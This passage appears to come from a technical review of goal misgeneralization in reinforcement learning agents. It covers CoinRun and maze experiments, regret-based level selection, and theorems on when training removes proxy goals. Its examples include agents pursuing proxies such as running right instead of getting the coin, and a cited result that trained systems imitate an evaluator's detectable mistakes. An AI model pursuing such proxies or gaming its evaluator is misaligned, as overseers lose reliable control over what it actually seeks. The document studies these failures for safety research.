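| Equal chances for both objects and for neither | 0.368 |
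| Last training goal only | 0.204 |
| All goals in order, without spillover between features | 0.177 |
| All goals, order ignored | 0.153 |
| All goals in order, with spillover (the full model) | 0.151 |
| One value per feature, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| One score per object, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The training history clearly matters, since a model that uses only the last goal does much worse than the full model. The order of the goals also has a real effect, but it explains only a small share of the differences between agents.

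The last two rows show the limits of the approach. An agent's score for an object is not quite the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. The full model is also much less reliable than watching the agent. It identifies the preferred object in 79% of pairs when only episodes that ended at one of the objects are counted.

In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The mismatch was 0.185, about half of the 0.378 that predicting equal chances would give. The fitting data didn't include the effects of a second stage, so the model must capture something about how values build up.

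The single-goal reading requires predictions like these, made before the test from a fairly short rule. But the rule describes each agent by a list of weights on colours and shapes, and a short name such as "seeks crosses" would lose much of this information, particularly for agents with two training goals.

Brown and Young ran each training sequence with only one seed, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from chance. They argue that the many permutations of goals partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over many agents. However, the 96 two-stage agents without distractors all continue from the same 12 networks, so a quirk in the network trained on the red cross would reappear in eight of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that a new seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. If that happens here too, no model based only on the list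 of goals can predict the change.

### Why shape counted for more than colour

Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line agents seemed to favour colour, largely because of the colour channels, but Brown and Young's agents mostly showed the opposite preference. Brown and Young attribute this to a built-in tendency of convolutional networks and cite two earlier studies of image recognition.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) examined networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers showed a network an object and two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and checked which it matched to the first. The network chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. Across 15 such networks trained with different seeds, the average rate of shape matches on the first set rose from 45% at the start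 of training to 63% by the end. The preference therefore came from training on those photographs as well as from the network's design.

The other study, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), gives a reason to expect the opposite result. Colour is much simpler for a network to recognise than shape, because a single pixel is enough to identify it.

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment closer to the maze tests. A reinforcement learning agent saw two objects in a simulated room and had to bump into the one that matched a word. Some words referred to shapes, some to colours, and a few invented words each referred to one combination of shape and colour, such as a black pencil. In the test, the agent was given an invented word and had to choose between two partial matches, such as a blue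 pencil and a black fork. It favoured colour after learning eight shape words and eight colour words, and favoured shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues concluded that the shape preference of ImageNet networks probably reflects their training data, which contain many more categories based on shape.

Other work also counts against a general preference for shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Colour was easier than shape to decode from the networks' internal activity, both before and after training. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, built networks that were about equally accurate on normal images but differed greatly in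 accuracy on images with reversed brightness, which keep the shapes and change the colours.

A better explanation may be how easily the network can pick up each feature in a given set of images, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In one of their experiments, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When both colours predicted it equally well, the network relied more on whichever object took up more pixels. If the size difference was large enough, it relied more on the bigger object even when that object's colour was the less reliable predictor.

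In the largest mazes of Langosco and colleagues, a visible line or gem covered only one to four pixels, so it had hardly any shape. Brown and Young drew every object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, where a cross looks quite different from a ring. This difference in size could explain why shape mattered so much more in Brown and Young's mazes, and shrinking their objects would be a simple test. It does not explain why colour channels still mattered in the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where the agents could see the shapes. However, those agents had trained on a line, which may be harder to recognise than a cross.

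Brown and Young's own figures suggest that agents have no general preference between shape and colour. The diamond has a lower fitted strength than both red and blue, but black lowers the average for colours. If they had trained their agents only on red and blue diamonds, they would probably have reported that colour dominates.

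## How much training diversity removes the proxy

The obvious way to remove a proxy is to include training levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. The share of these levels an agent needs ranges from 2% or less to about 10% across experiments.

### Two thousand moved coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin was in a random place instead of at the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

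They measured how often an agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level when the coin could be anywhere. The baseline is again the invisible coin, which an agent can only hit by accident. Suppose, to take invented figures, that an agent hit it in 40% of levels. An agent that ignores coins would then misgeneralize in at most 60% of levels, so a measured rate of 55% would be hardly any improvement.

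A low rate could also mean that agents died or got stuck before the end. Langosco and colleagues reported such failures separately, but measured them on the training levels, where the coin was usually in its normal place.

If 2% of the usual 100,000 training levels have a randomly placed coin, that is 2,000 levels. Training lasts 200 million time steps, an average of 2,000 per level. If a level takes 100 steps to finish, the agent plays each one about 20 times and encounters a randomly placed coin about 40,000 times.

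Some of those levels don't penalize running right, because the randomly placed coin lies on the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a simple program in *CoinRun* that only moved and jumped to the right, and it collected 55.5% of randomly placed coins. At that rate, only about 900 of the 100,000 levels would clearly distinguish pursuing the coin from running to the right-hand end.

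Levels with randomly placed coins can take up a larger share of training steps than of levels, because an agent that misses the coin can spend up to 1,000 steps in a level. If ordinary levels take 100 steps and the agent misses half of the random coins, the 2% of levels with random coins make up about 10% of its early training steps. Langosco and colleagues tried no share of levels between zero and 2%, so a share below 2% might also have worked.

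### Moving the reward a short way

Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with cheese that could appear anywhere in a region whose size ranged from 1, the corner square alone, to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

This seems to conflict with the CoinRun result, but the two sets of levels rule out different proxies. With a region of 5 by 5 squares, the cheese is away from the exact corner in most training mazes. Those mazes are distinguishing levels only if the proxy is the corner square. An agent that heads for the top right part of the maze and then looks for cheese would lose little reward in them. The moved coins in CoinRun could be anywhere, so an agent could not have relied on heading for one region. A figure like 2% therefore means little unless we know which proxy the levels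 distinguish from the goal.

Shah and colleagues also moved the reward only a short way, but their agents did learn the intended goal. They trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed somewhere in the last 20% of each level's length, and the agents then collected coins anywhere in the level. The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, apparently giving three possible places, so the coin would have been away from the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. The randomly selected episodes in *coinrun videos* show an agent trained this way getting the coin while dodging monsters and obstacles.

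The difference between the two games may come from what the agents can see. CoinRun's view scrolls with the character, so a coin near the end of the level looks much like one halfway along. A maze agent sees the whole maze and can always tell whether the cheese is in its usual region. But the two groups also used different learning algorithms, and Shah and colleagues' agents had memory, so we can't tell from the results which difference mattered.

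In Monster Gridworld, lengthening the 25-step training episodes fixed the misgeneralization. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as a random agent.

The longer episodes include a stretch without monsters, and the short ones almost never do. That stretch could fill up to three-quarters of a 100-step episode, so this result doesn't show that a small share of varied experience is enough to remove the proxy. Shah and colleagues didn't test any episode lengths between 25 and 100 steps.

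An agent can also create the missing situations itself, sometimes losing a lot of reward as a result. In Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops and never stops learning. The grid holds up to ten trees, and new ones appear more slowly when few are left. When none are left, a new tree has a one in a million chance of appearing at each step. At first the agent chopped so badly that chopping faster always increased its reward. It then cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, earned almost nothing for a long time, and only later learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent never recovered.

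### Thresholds in three gridworlds

The most detailed measurements come from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, in which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100%. In their environment, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees the whole grid.

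| Environment | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here, known as domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed mix throughout. Below these shares, agents did well in the usual levels but poorly in distinguishing levels. The researchers also scored the agents on the proxy, for example by whether the mouse reached the empty corner. Agents scored high on the proxy where they earned little of the intended reward, so they had not just lost their abilities.

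Each round of training used 256 new levels and 32,768 steps. A run of 200 million steps therefore included about 1.6 million levels, and a 10% share meant about 156,000 distinguishing ones. That is far more than the 2,000 in CoinRun, although the CoinRun agents could play the same levels repeatedly. Counted in steps, 10% of this run is 20 million, compared with 4 million for 2% of the CoinRun run. (The keys-and-chests agents trained for twice as long.)

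The threshold depended on some details of the set-up. When the cheese was on a dish and 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued beyond 200 million steps. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, extra training helped less and less, and agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still misgeneralized more than agents trained with most of the level-selection methods for 200 million.

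The threshold also depended on how prominent the proxy was in the agent's input. The agent receives the grid as layers of yes-or-no values. In the main experiments, one layer marked the cheese and six identical layers marked the dish, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to encourage dish-seeking. With a single dish layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The 1% figure in the table therefore applies to a dish with six layers, and other proxies will have their own thresholds.

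An average over many levels can hide partial success, so for each training set-up in the corner environment, the researchers ran one agent in the 122 levels that differ only in the cheese's position. They then coloured each square of a map by the reward the agent earned when the cheese was on that square.

As the share of distinguishing levels rose, agents reached the cheese in more positions, but they still missed it in some. The same agent in the same maze could go to cheese on one square and miss it on another, so neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behavior. The 10% threshold is therefore the end of a gradual change. The maps record only reward, so they don't show whether the mouse went to the corner or got stuck when it missed the cheese. They also come from one seed per set-up and one arrangement of walls.

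### Choosing levels by regret

In ordinary training, a rare distinguishing level comes up once and then disappears among thousands of others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with methods that look for such levels and repeat them, using the agent's regret. For a policy π in a level θ, regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where *V* is the average discounted reward. Take a mouse that always runs to the top left corner. If the cheese is there, its regret is close to zero. If the cheese is 20 steps away in another direction, the best policy earns 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, and the mouse earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98. Nobody has to know what the proxy is, because the lost reward is enough to mark the level.

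The simpler of the two selection methods, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two-thirds of rounds, it draws new levels from the training mix and runs the current agent in them without training it. Levels with high estimated regret enter the store and displace others. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store, mostly those with the highest regret, and the method updates their regret estimates. The agent can therefore train on a distinguishing level repeatedly until it learns to reach the cheese there. Regret on that level then falls, and other levels take its place.

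The second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. After each round of training on those levels, it applies 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could multiply distinguishing levels only after finding one in the training mix.

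With the cheese in the corner, both methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels. Ordinary training failed at that share, and some versions of the two methods succeeded with even fewer. When ACCEL used exact regret, it was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At 0.001%, the training mix supplies only about 16 distinguishing levels in a run of 200 million training steps, so nearly all of the agent's experience with them must have come from repeats and edited copies.

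When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, these versions had none to select. An idealized form of the training provably prevents goal misgeneralization, but only if it can choose from all the levels the agent might later meet. A variant of ACCEL whose edits could also move the cheese succeeded even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels, because its edits created them.

Choosing the levels where the agent earns the least reward would not work as well as choosing by regret. When the researchers tried it in the corner environment, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels, compared with about 18% of the usual levels. No policy can earn reward in such levels, so an agent learns nothing from them. The resulting agents did badly even in the usual levels. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because the best achievable reward in an impossible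 level is also zero, so its regret is zero and it is not selected.

### When estimated regret misleads

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best achievable reward in each level, which is usually unknown. For the cheese environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated it from the shortest path. For keys and chests, they had a program check 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects in each level. Exact calculation isn't feasible for larger problems, so they also tested an estimate that needs no knowledge of the game. It subtracts the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there.

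This estimate failed in keys and chests. A distinguishing level has only three chests, and an agent that is busy collecting keys is unlikely to open them all quickly by chance. Suppose it opens one chest every time it plays the level. Its best result and its average are both 1, so the estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more chests. In a usual level, with ten chests and three keys, it might open two on average and three on its best attempt. The estimated regret there is 1, so the usual level goes into the store and the distinguishing one does not. (These figures are invented and ignore discounting.)

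With this estimate, selection did not increase the share of distinguishing levels in keys and chests, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. It also did worse than the simpler replay method, probably because it made more copies of the wrong levels.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness. In its mazes, a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Estimates based on the best past result tend to miss the blocked levels, because the agent rarely has a good result in them. The paper's alternative uses the critic's forecasts. If the forecast was high at some point in a run and the agent's prospects then fell, the size of the fall counts towards the regret estimate.

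A critic that overestimates returns can give impossible levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. The method therefore again depends on at least one success, though that success no longer has to be especially good. They designed the estimate to produce agents that solve more levels, and it is unclear whether it would also stop an agent from collecting surplus keys.

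### Varied levels without rewards

All of these methods need a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement in CoinRun. They first trained an agent in the usual way, then had it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it moved mainly right. They saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level, without labelling them or giving the agent any reward.

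The ACE algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each function and picked the correct function, which gave the algorithm a single bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function in place of the real reward.

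| Agent | Random coins collected |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

Each figure comes from 50,000 levels, so the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. The right-moving program is a cruder baseline than an invisible coin because it does nothing to avoid monsters and lava. The ordinary agent's 3.6-point lead over it could therefore come entirely from surviving longer. The ACE agent's lead is harder to explain that way, especially because Armstrong and colleagues show it turning back for a coin it has passed, in a level where the ordinary agent keeps jumping against the wall.

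The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Some were probably too hard to reach safely, and 100,000 steps is a short period of training. The old proxy may also have partly survived, since Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training can persist after a second.

ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrives at its two candidates. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a related method for classification. The method trains several functions that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data, then uses a few labelled examples to choose between them. In one test, the labelled photographs always showed waterbirds against water, so a function could fit the labels by identifying either the bird or the background. The method needs some unlabelled photographs in which the bird and background don't match, such as a waterbird on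 land.

The same condition applies to ACE. It could treat "coin" and "right-hand end" as separate candidates because its 50 levels included moved coins. If every coin in those levels had been yellow and round, as coins usually are, the images could not have separated "get the coin" from "get the yellow thing". ACE doesn't need rewards in the varied levels, but someone still has to supply levels that vary the relevant features.

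### Features that stayed fixed

None of these studies reports testing a repaired agent on a feature that its training had not varied. Langosco and colleagues tested their repaired CoinRun agents with moved coins, and they appear to have run their passable-wall test only on an agent with ordinary training. Shah and colleagues also moved the coin, and in Monster Gridworld they ran longer episodes. In the three gridworlds, the walls and starting point also differed between test levels, but they had varied in the same way throughout training.

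The maze agent trained with a 5 by 5 cheese region is a partial exception, because other researchers later tested it without inner walls. It moved aimlessly there, but training had not fully corrected its behavior, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent that reliably goes to the cheese would behave.

Shah and colleagues see a core difficulty in anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment. They point out that even datasets for image classification, a comparatively simple task, often lack the necessary variety.

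The gridworlds could test this directly. Suppose the cheese is always on a dish, and both are usually in the top left corner. If 10% of the training levels place both elsewhere, the agent should stop relying on the corner, but training would still not favor seeking the cheese over seeking the dish. The agent would pass every test that moves them together, so only a test that separates them would show which one it had learned to seek.

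## Why a few counterexamples can remove a proxy, and what that shows

When 2% of CoinRun levels have a randomly placed coin, running right still works in the other 98%. Those ordinary levels don't favour the proxy, because an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end earn the same reward there. Only the levels with a randomly placed coin affect which goal earns more, so even a few of them can remove the proxy if enough reward is at stake for training to respond.

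### Average reward and worst-case regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems. One concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average reward over a fixed mix of levels. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best achievable reward there. In every other level, any policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the intended goal. The theorem assumes that a share α of the training levels, and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards, are distinguishing. It also assumes that the reward *V* in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that training ends within ε of the best possible average.

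If α ≤ ε, then at least one policy π pursues the proxy perfectly in the later levels and satisfies both

$$V(\pi;\text{training}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{training}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V(\pi;\text{later}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{later}) - \beta C$$

So training can end with π even though π does badly later. The proof builds π level by level, which is possible because the policy observes which level it is in. In distinguishing levels, π follows a policy that is ideal for the proxy and bad for the intended goal. In other levels, it follows any policy that is ideal for the proxy. It loses nothing in the ordinary training levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. It loses more than *C* in a share β of the later levels.

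The condition α ≤ ε applies to a proxy that loses all the reward in distinguishing levels. A proxy that loses only part of that reward lowers the expected reward by less. If 2% of levels are distinguishing and the proxy loses half the reward in them, it loses 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%, of the expected reward. Training permits this proxy if it stops within 5% of the optimum, but rules it out if it gets within 0.5%.

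The other theorem concerns training that minimizes the agent's worst regret in any level θ, instead of maximizing its average reward. With *G* for regret, if a policy comes within ε of the best possible result,

$$\max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\theta} G(\pi';\theta) + \varepsilon$$

then for every mix Λ of the same levels

$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

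The proof is short. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level, and so is its average over any mix. How rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mix makes no difference, as the same half-losing proxy illustrates:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Average loss from the proxy | Worst-case regret | Permitted within 5% of the best average? | Permitted within 0.5% of the best average? | Permitted within 5% of the lowest worst-case regret? |
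|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | No | No | No |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 50% | Yes | Yes | No |

Training that rules out an agent that always follows the proxy can still permit one that sometimes does. If 2% of levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, an agent that follows the proxy in half of those levels and the intended goal in the other half loses only 0.5% on average, so training that gets within 0.5% of the optimum permits it.

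### What the theorems assume

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce a misgeneralizing policy, but not that it probably will. Many other policies also come within ε of the optimum, including ones that pursue the intended goal, and the theorem doesn't account for which of these the learning method tends to produce. That tendency clearly matters, because removing the corner proxy took roughly ten times as many distinguishing levels as removing the dish proxy, even though the mouse lost about as much reward per distinguishing level with either one.

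Both theorems also assume that the reward in the rare levels is correct. That is easy to arrange in CoinRun, where the game registers every coin the agent touches. Friedl and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If the labels are right throughout training, predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward. Code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice would separate the two goals, but the engineer would mislabel it, so adding it to the training data would reward the proxy of predicting the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal for the training reward imitates the evaluator.

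The guarantee from minimizing regret covers any shift, including a combination of shifts, within the space of levels that training can choose from. If every coin in that space is yellow, the guarantee doesn't extend to red coins.

It also weakens when the agent sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun. Suppose two levels look alike at the start but require opposite first moves, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.3 in one of them. Minimizing the worst regret then doesn't require a regret below 0.3 in any other level, and the agent could keep a proxy that has a regret of 0.3 in levels with a moved coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement that keeps reducing regret in the other levels once the worst case can't improve.

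### One maze fits many goals

The theorems compare the intended goal with one named proxy, but behaviour in a single environment usually fits many goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this problem for an observer trying to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an optimal agent does. A more troublesome kind arises when one environment never forces the agent to choose between two things it values.

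In their example, an agent in a grid maze always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. Both accounts fit every move in that maze. In a maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. Another maze shows that it prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, *y* must then be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as *x*.

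Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose where each action leads needs only on the order of log(*d*/ε) environments to find the rewards of *d* states to within ε. The experimenter first pairs the states and has the agent choose within each pair. Each such environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 21 environments, with seven each for finding the best state, finding the worst and adjusting the odds.

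An experimenter who can only build walls has less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated this case on a 10 by 10 grid with rewards of up to 10. Even the best method that used a single maze got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. They report that repeatedly picking the maze expected to rule out the most reward functions worked well.

A small set of moved coins can remove a proxy partly because placing coins at random separates the coin from the wall, the corner and every other fixed place at once.

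Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent with one fixed reward function, which is the single-goal reading. Their method could also provide evidence against that reading. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere fits any behaviour, so it can never be ruled out. But if the agent's behaviour across enough environments rules out every other candidate, then no single reward function explains the agent. With real agents, the method would need to allow for mistakes, since one wrong turn could otherwise eliminate the correct reward function.

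### A wrong goal that fits the training data

Friedl and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training, a lemma about ambiguous environments. The proof considers an agent that models the world accurately and acts optimally for the wrong goal under all conditions. Under the training conditions, whatever is optimal for that goal is also optimal for the intended one. The agent therefore earns the highest possible reward, which gives no basis for changing the agent if training uses only reward. Under some other condition, everything that is optimal for the agent's goal is very bad for the intended one. An agent can therefore have a perfect training record and understand its environment well, yet still pursue a proxy.

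Friedl and colleagues consider only perfectly optimal agents. For these agents, a single training level in which the two goals have different optimal policies, however rare, ends the ambiguity between the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a rare counterexample may not be enough to remove the proxy. The two results are compatible because, in real training, an agent that pursues the proxy may lose too little reward on rare counterexamples to change what it learns.

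### What success under many shifts requires

Agents that do well under a wide range of shifts must have learned a good deal about their environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers shifts that directly alter one or more variables, such as moving an object or fixing a measurement at some value. It proves that, in all but a few finely tuned environments, if an agent keeps its regret low under all such shifts and random mixtures of them, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The outsider changes the proportions in a mixture until the agent's decision changes, then uses the proportions at which this happens to calculate the probabilities that link the variables. The model is more accurate when the agent's regret is lower.

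Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The result is about what an agent must know and doesn't determine which goal it pursues. Richens and Everitt take the agent's goal as given, and they also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other goal defined on the same variables. An agent that knew enough to reach the coin under every shift would therefore also know enough to reach the wall.

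The theorem doesn't apply directly to CoinRun because it covers only decisions that don't change the environment, though Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to decisions that do. It also requires success under shifts in every relevant variable, and the repaired CoinRun agents have shown only that they can handle moved coins. They could do that with a coin detector and a habit of approaching coins.

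Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for tasks with many steps. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as a series of states to reach in order. If it can handle instructions with up to *n* steps and fails at most a fraction δ more often than an ideal agent, its choices determine each transition probability *P* of the environment with an error of at most

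$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an otherwise ideal agent that can follow 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice *P*. A competent agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events, and distinguishing levels are often rare. The CoinRun agent also never receives instructions, so it has not had to learn what would serve other goals.

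Better knowledge can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that predicts reward. If the reward predictions are systematically wrong, predicting results better helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. Training on more varied levels could have that effect if it improves the agent's skills but leaves the proxy unchanged.

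### Preventing a proxy and correcting one

The finding that a small share of varied levels is enough to remove the proxy can be read in at least four ways. The agent may have been only weakly disposed to follow the proxy. The original training levels may have been consistent with more than one goal. The correction may work only while training continues. Or the agent may have replaced the proxy with a narrower one. These readings can overlap, and each could be right for some agents.

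The experiments that varied the share of distinguishing levels mixed those levels in from the start. They measured what it takes to prevent a proxy from taking over, and correcting an agent that already has one may be harder. A simple model illustrates why. Suppose that in a distinguishing level an agent goes to the coin with probability σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and otherwise goes to the end. If training raises *x* in proportion to the effect on average reward, then

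$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto \alpha\,\sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x))$$

An undecided agent starts at *x* = 0 and takes half of the coins. An agent with an established proxy might start at *x* = −5 and take 0.7% of them. At first it improves nearly 40 times more slowly than the undecided agent, because it hardly ever gets the reward that would reinforce the better choice. It needs about 13 times as long to reach the point of taking 90% of the coins. Real networks share weights between situations and differ from this model in many other ways, so the exact factors mean little.

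In the closest experiment so far, Armstrong and colleagues took a CoinRun agent that had learned to go right and briefly retrained it with an inferred reward, but this retraining doesn't show how hard the old proxy was to correct.

### Was the proxy shallow?

The argument for a shallow proxy is that a few counterexamples were enough to remove it. Some evidence fits this. The original CoinRun agent collected slightly more coins than expected by chance, and the maze agent's network represented distant cheese even when the cheese hardly affected the agent's moves. These agents may already have had most of what they needed to pursue the intended goal.

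But even if only 2% of levels are counterexamples, a long training run gives the agent millions of steps of practice on them. The ordinary levels don't undo that practice, because an agent that seeks the coin does just as well in them as one that follows the proxy. With enough training, even a strongly learned proxy could gradually disappear.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' longer runs with the cheese on a dish support this. A 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough there, which is 2 million of 200 million steps. A 0.1% share took longer to work, and is 1.5 million steps in a run of 1.5 billion. At 0.01%, a run of that length would include only 150,000 such steps, which may be why extra training helped less at lower shares. The total number of steps spent in distinguishing levels therefore seems to matter more than the share of those levels.

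The strength of the network's bias towards a proxy also matters, since marking the dish in six input layers instead of one made misgeneralization more likely. One could call a proxy with one layer shallow and a proxy with six layers deep, but the share of counterexamples needed to remove a proxy is a poor measure of its depth unless the amount of training and the reward at stake are the same.

### Had the training levels left the goal open?

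The later agents had information that the first ones lacked. If the reward never distinguished the coin from the end of the level, it seems misleading to call the first agents mistaken and the later ones corrected. The ambiguity lemma supports this reading, as does Ramanauskas and Şimşek's finding that agents with different seeds learned to rely on different colour channels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the cheese and the dish play symmetrical roles in the dish environment, apart from the extra layers that mark the dish. With one layer each, and both objects always on the same square, neither the input nor the reward favours one over the other. In that setting, even a small share of levels that separated the objects made ordinary training fairly robust, as one would expect if the other levels had left open which object the agent learned to pursue.

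The CoinRun agents consistently went right across several seeds, so the learning method must have favoured that proxy even though the reward was ambiguous. Missing information also can't fully explain misgeneralization when a larger share of training levels distinguishes the goal from the proxy. With 1% of such levels, an ordinary run in the corner environment included about 15,600 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, yet agents still misgeneralized. Missing information therefore explains the results well when training includes no counterexamples. When it includes a few, one also has to consider how much reward they involve and how much practice they provide.

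### Does the correction last?

The repaired CoinRun agents still collected coins after training ended, when researchers usually test agents with fixed weights. This contradicts the literal claim that correction works only while training continues. It is more plausible that the proxy would return if the agent then trained only on ordinary levels.

The best argument for this is that ordinary levels don't maintain the correction. They reward the coin-seeker and the end-seeker equally, so other pressures could determine which one the agent becomes. For instance, running right might be easier for the network to represent, or changes that improve its jumping might happen to weaken its response to coins. But equal reward also means that ordinary levels don't directly push the agent back towards the proxy. In the simple model above, α would be zero and *x* would stay where it was.

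Experiments with agents that train in stages suggest that learned values often last. Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from a first stage after those preferences were no longer rewarded in a second. A preference for the intended goal might last in the same way. But those agents moved on to a new goal, whereas a relapse into the proxy would have to happen under the same reward.

Selecting training levels by regret gives some protection against relapse, but only while training continues. If the agent starts to ignore the cheese again, levels where this loses reward will again produce high regret, and the method can select them when they reappear.

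### A narrower proxy

An agent that no longer runs past moved coins may still not be pursuing coins themselves. It could be seeking yellow round things, or coins in the kinds of places where training put them. The theory strongly supports this reading, because the theorem about ordinary training applies again to whatever proxy remains. Suppose 2% of levels have moved coins, and a tenth of those coins lie on an unusual kind of ledge. An agent that ignores only the coins on such ledges goes wrong in 0.2% of levels. If it loses half the reward in those levels, its average loss is 0.1%, so training that gets within 0.5% of the optimum can leave the error uncorrected. In general, correction can stop once the average loss from the remaining proxy is less than ε.

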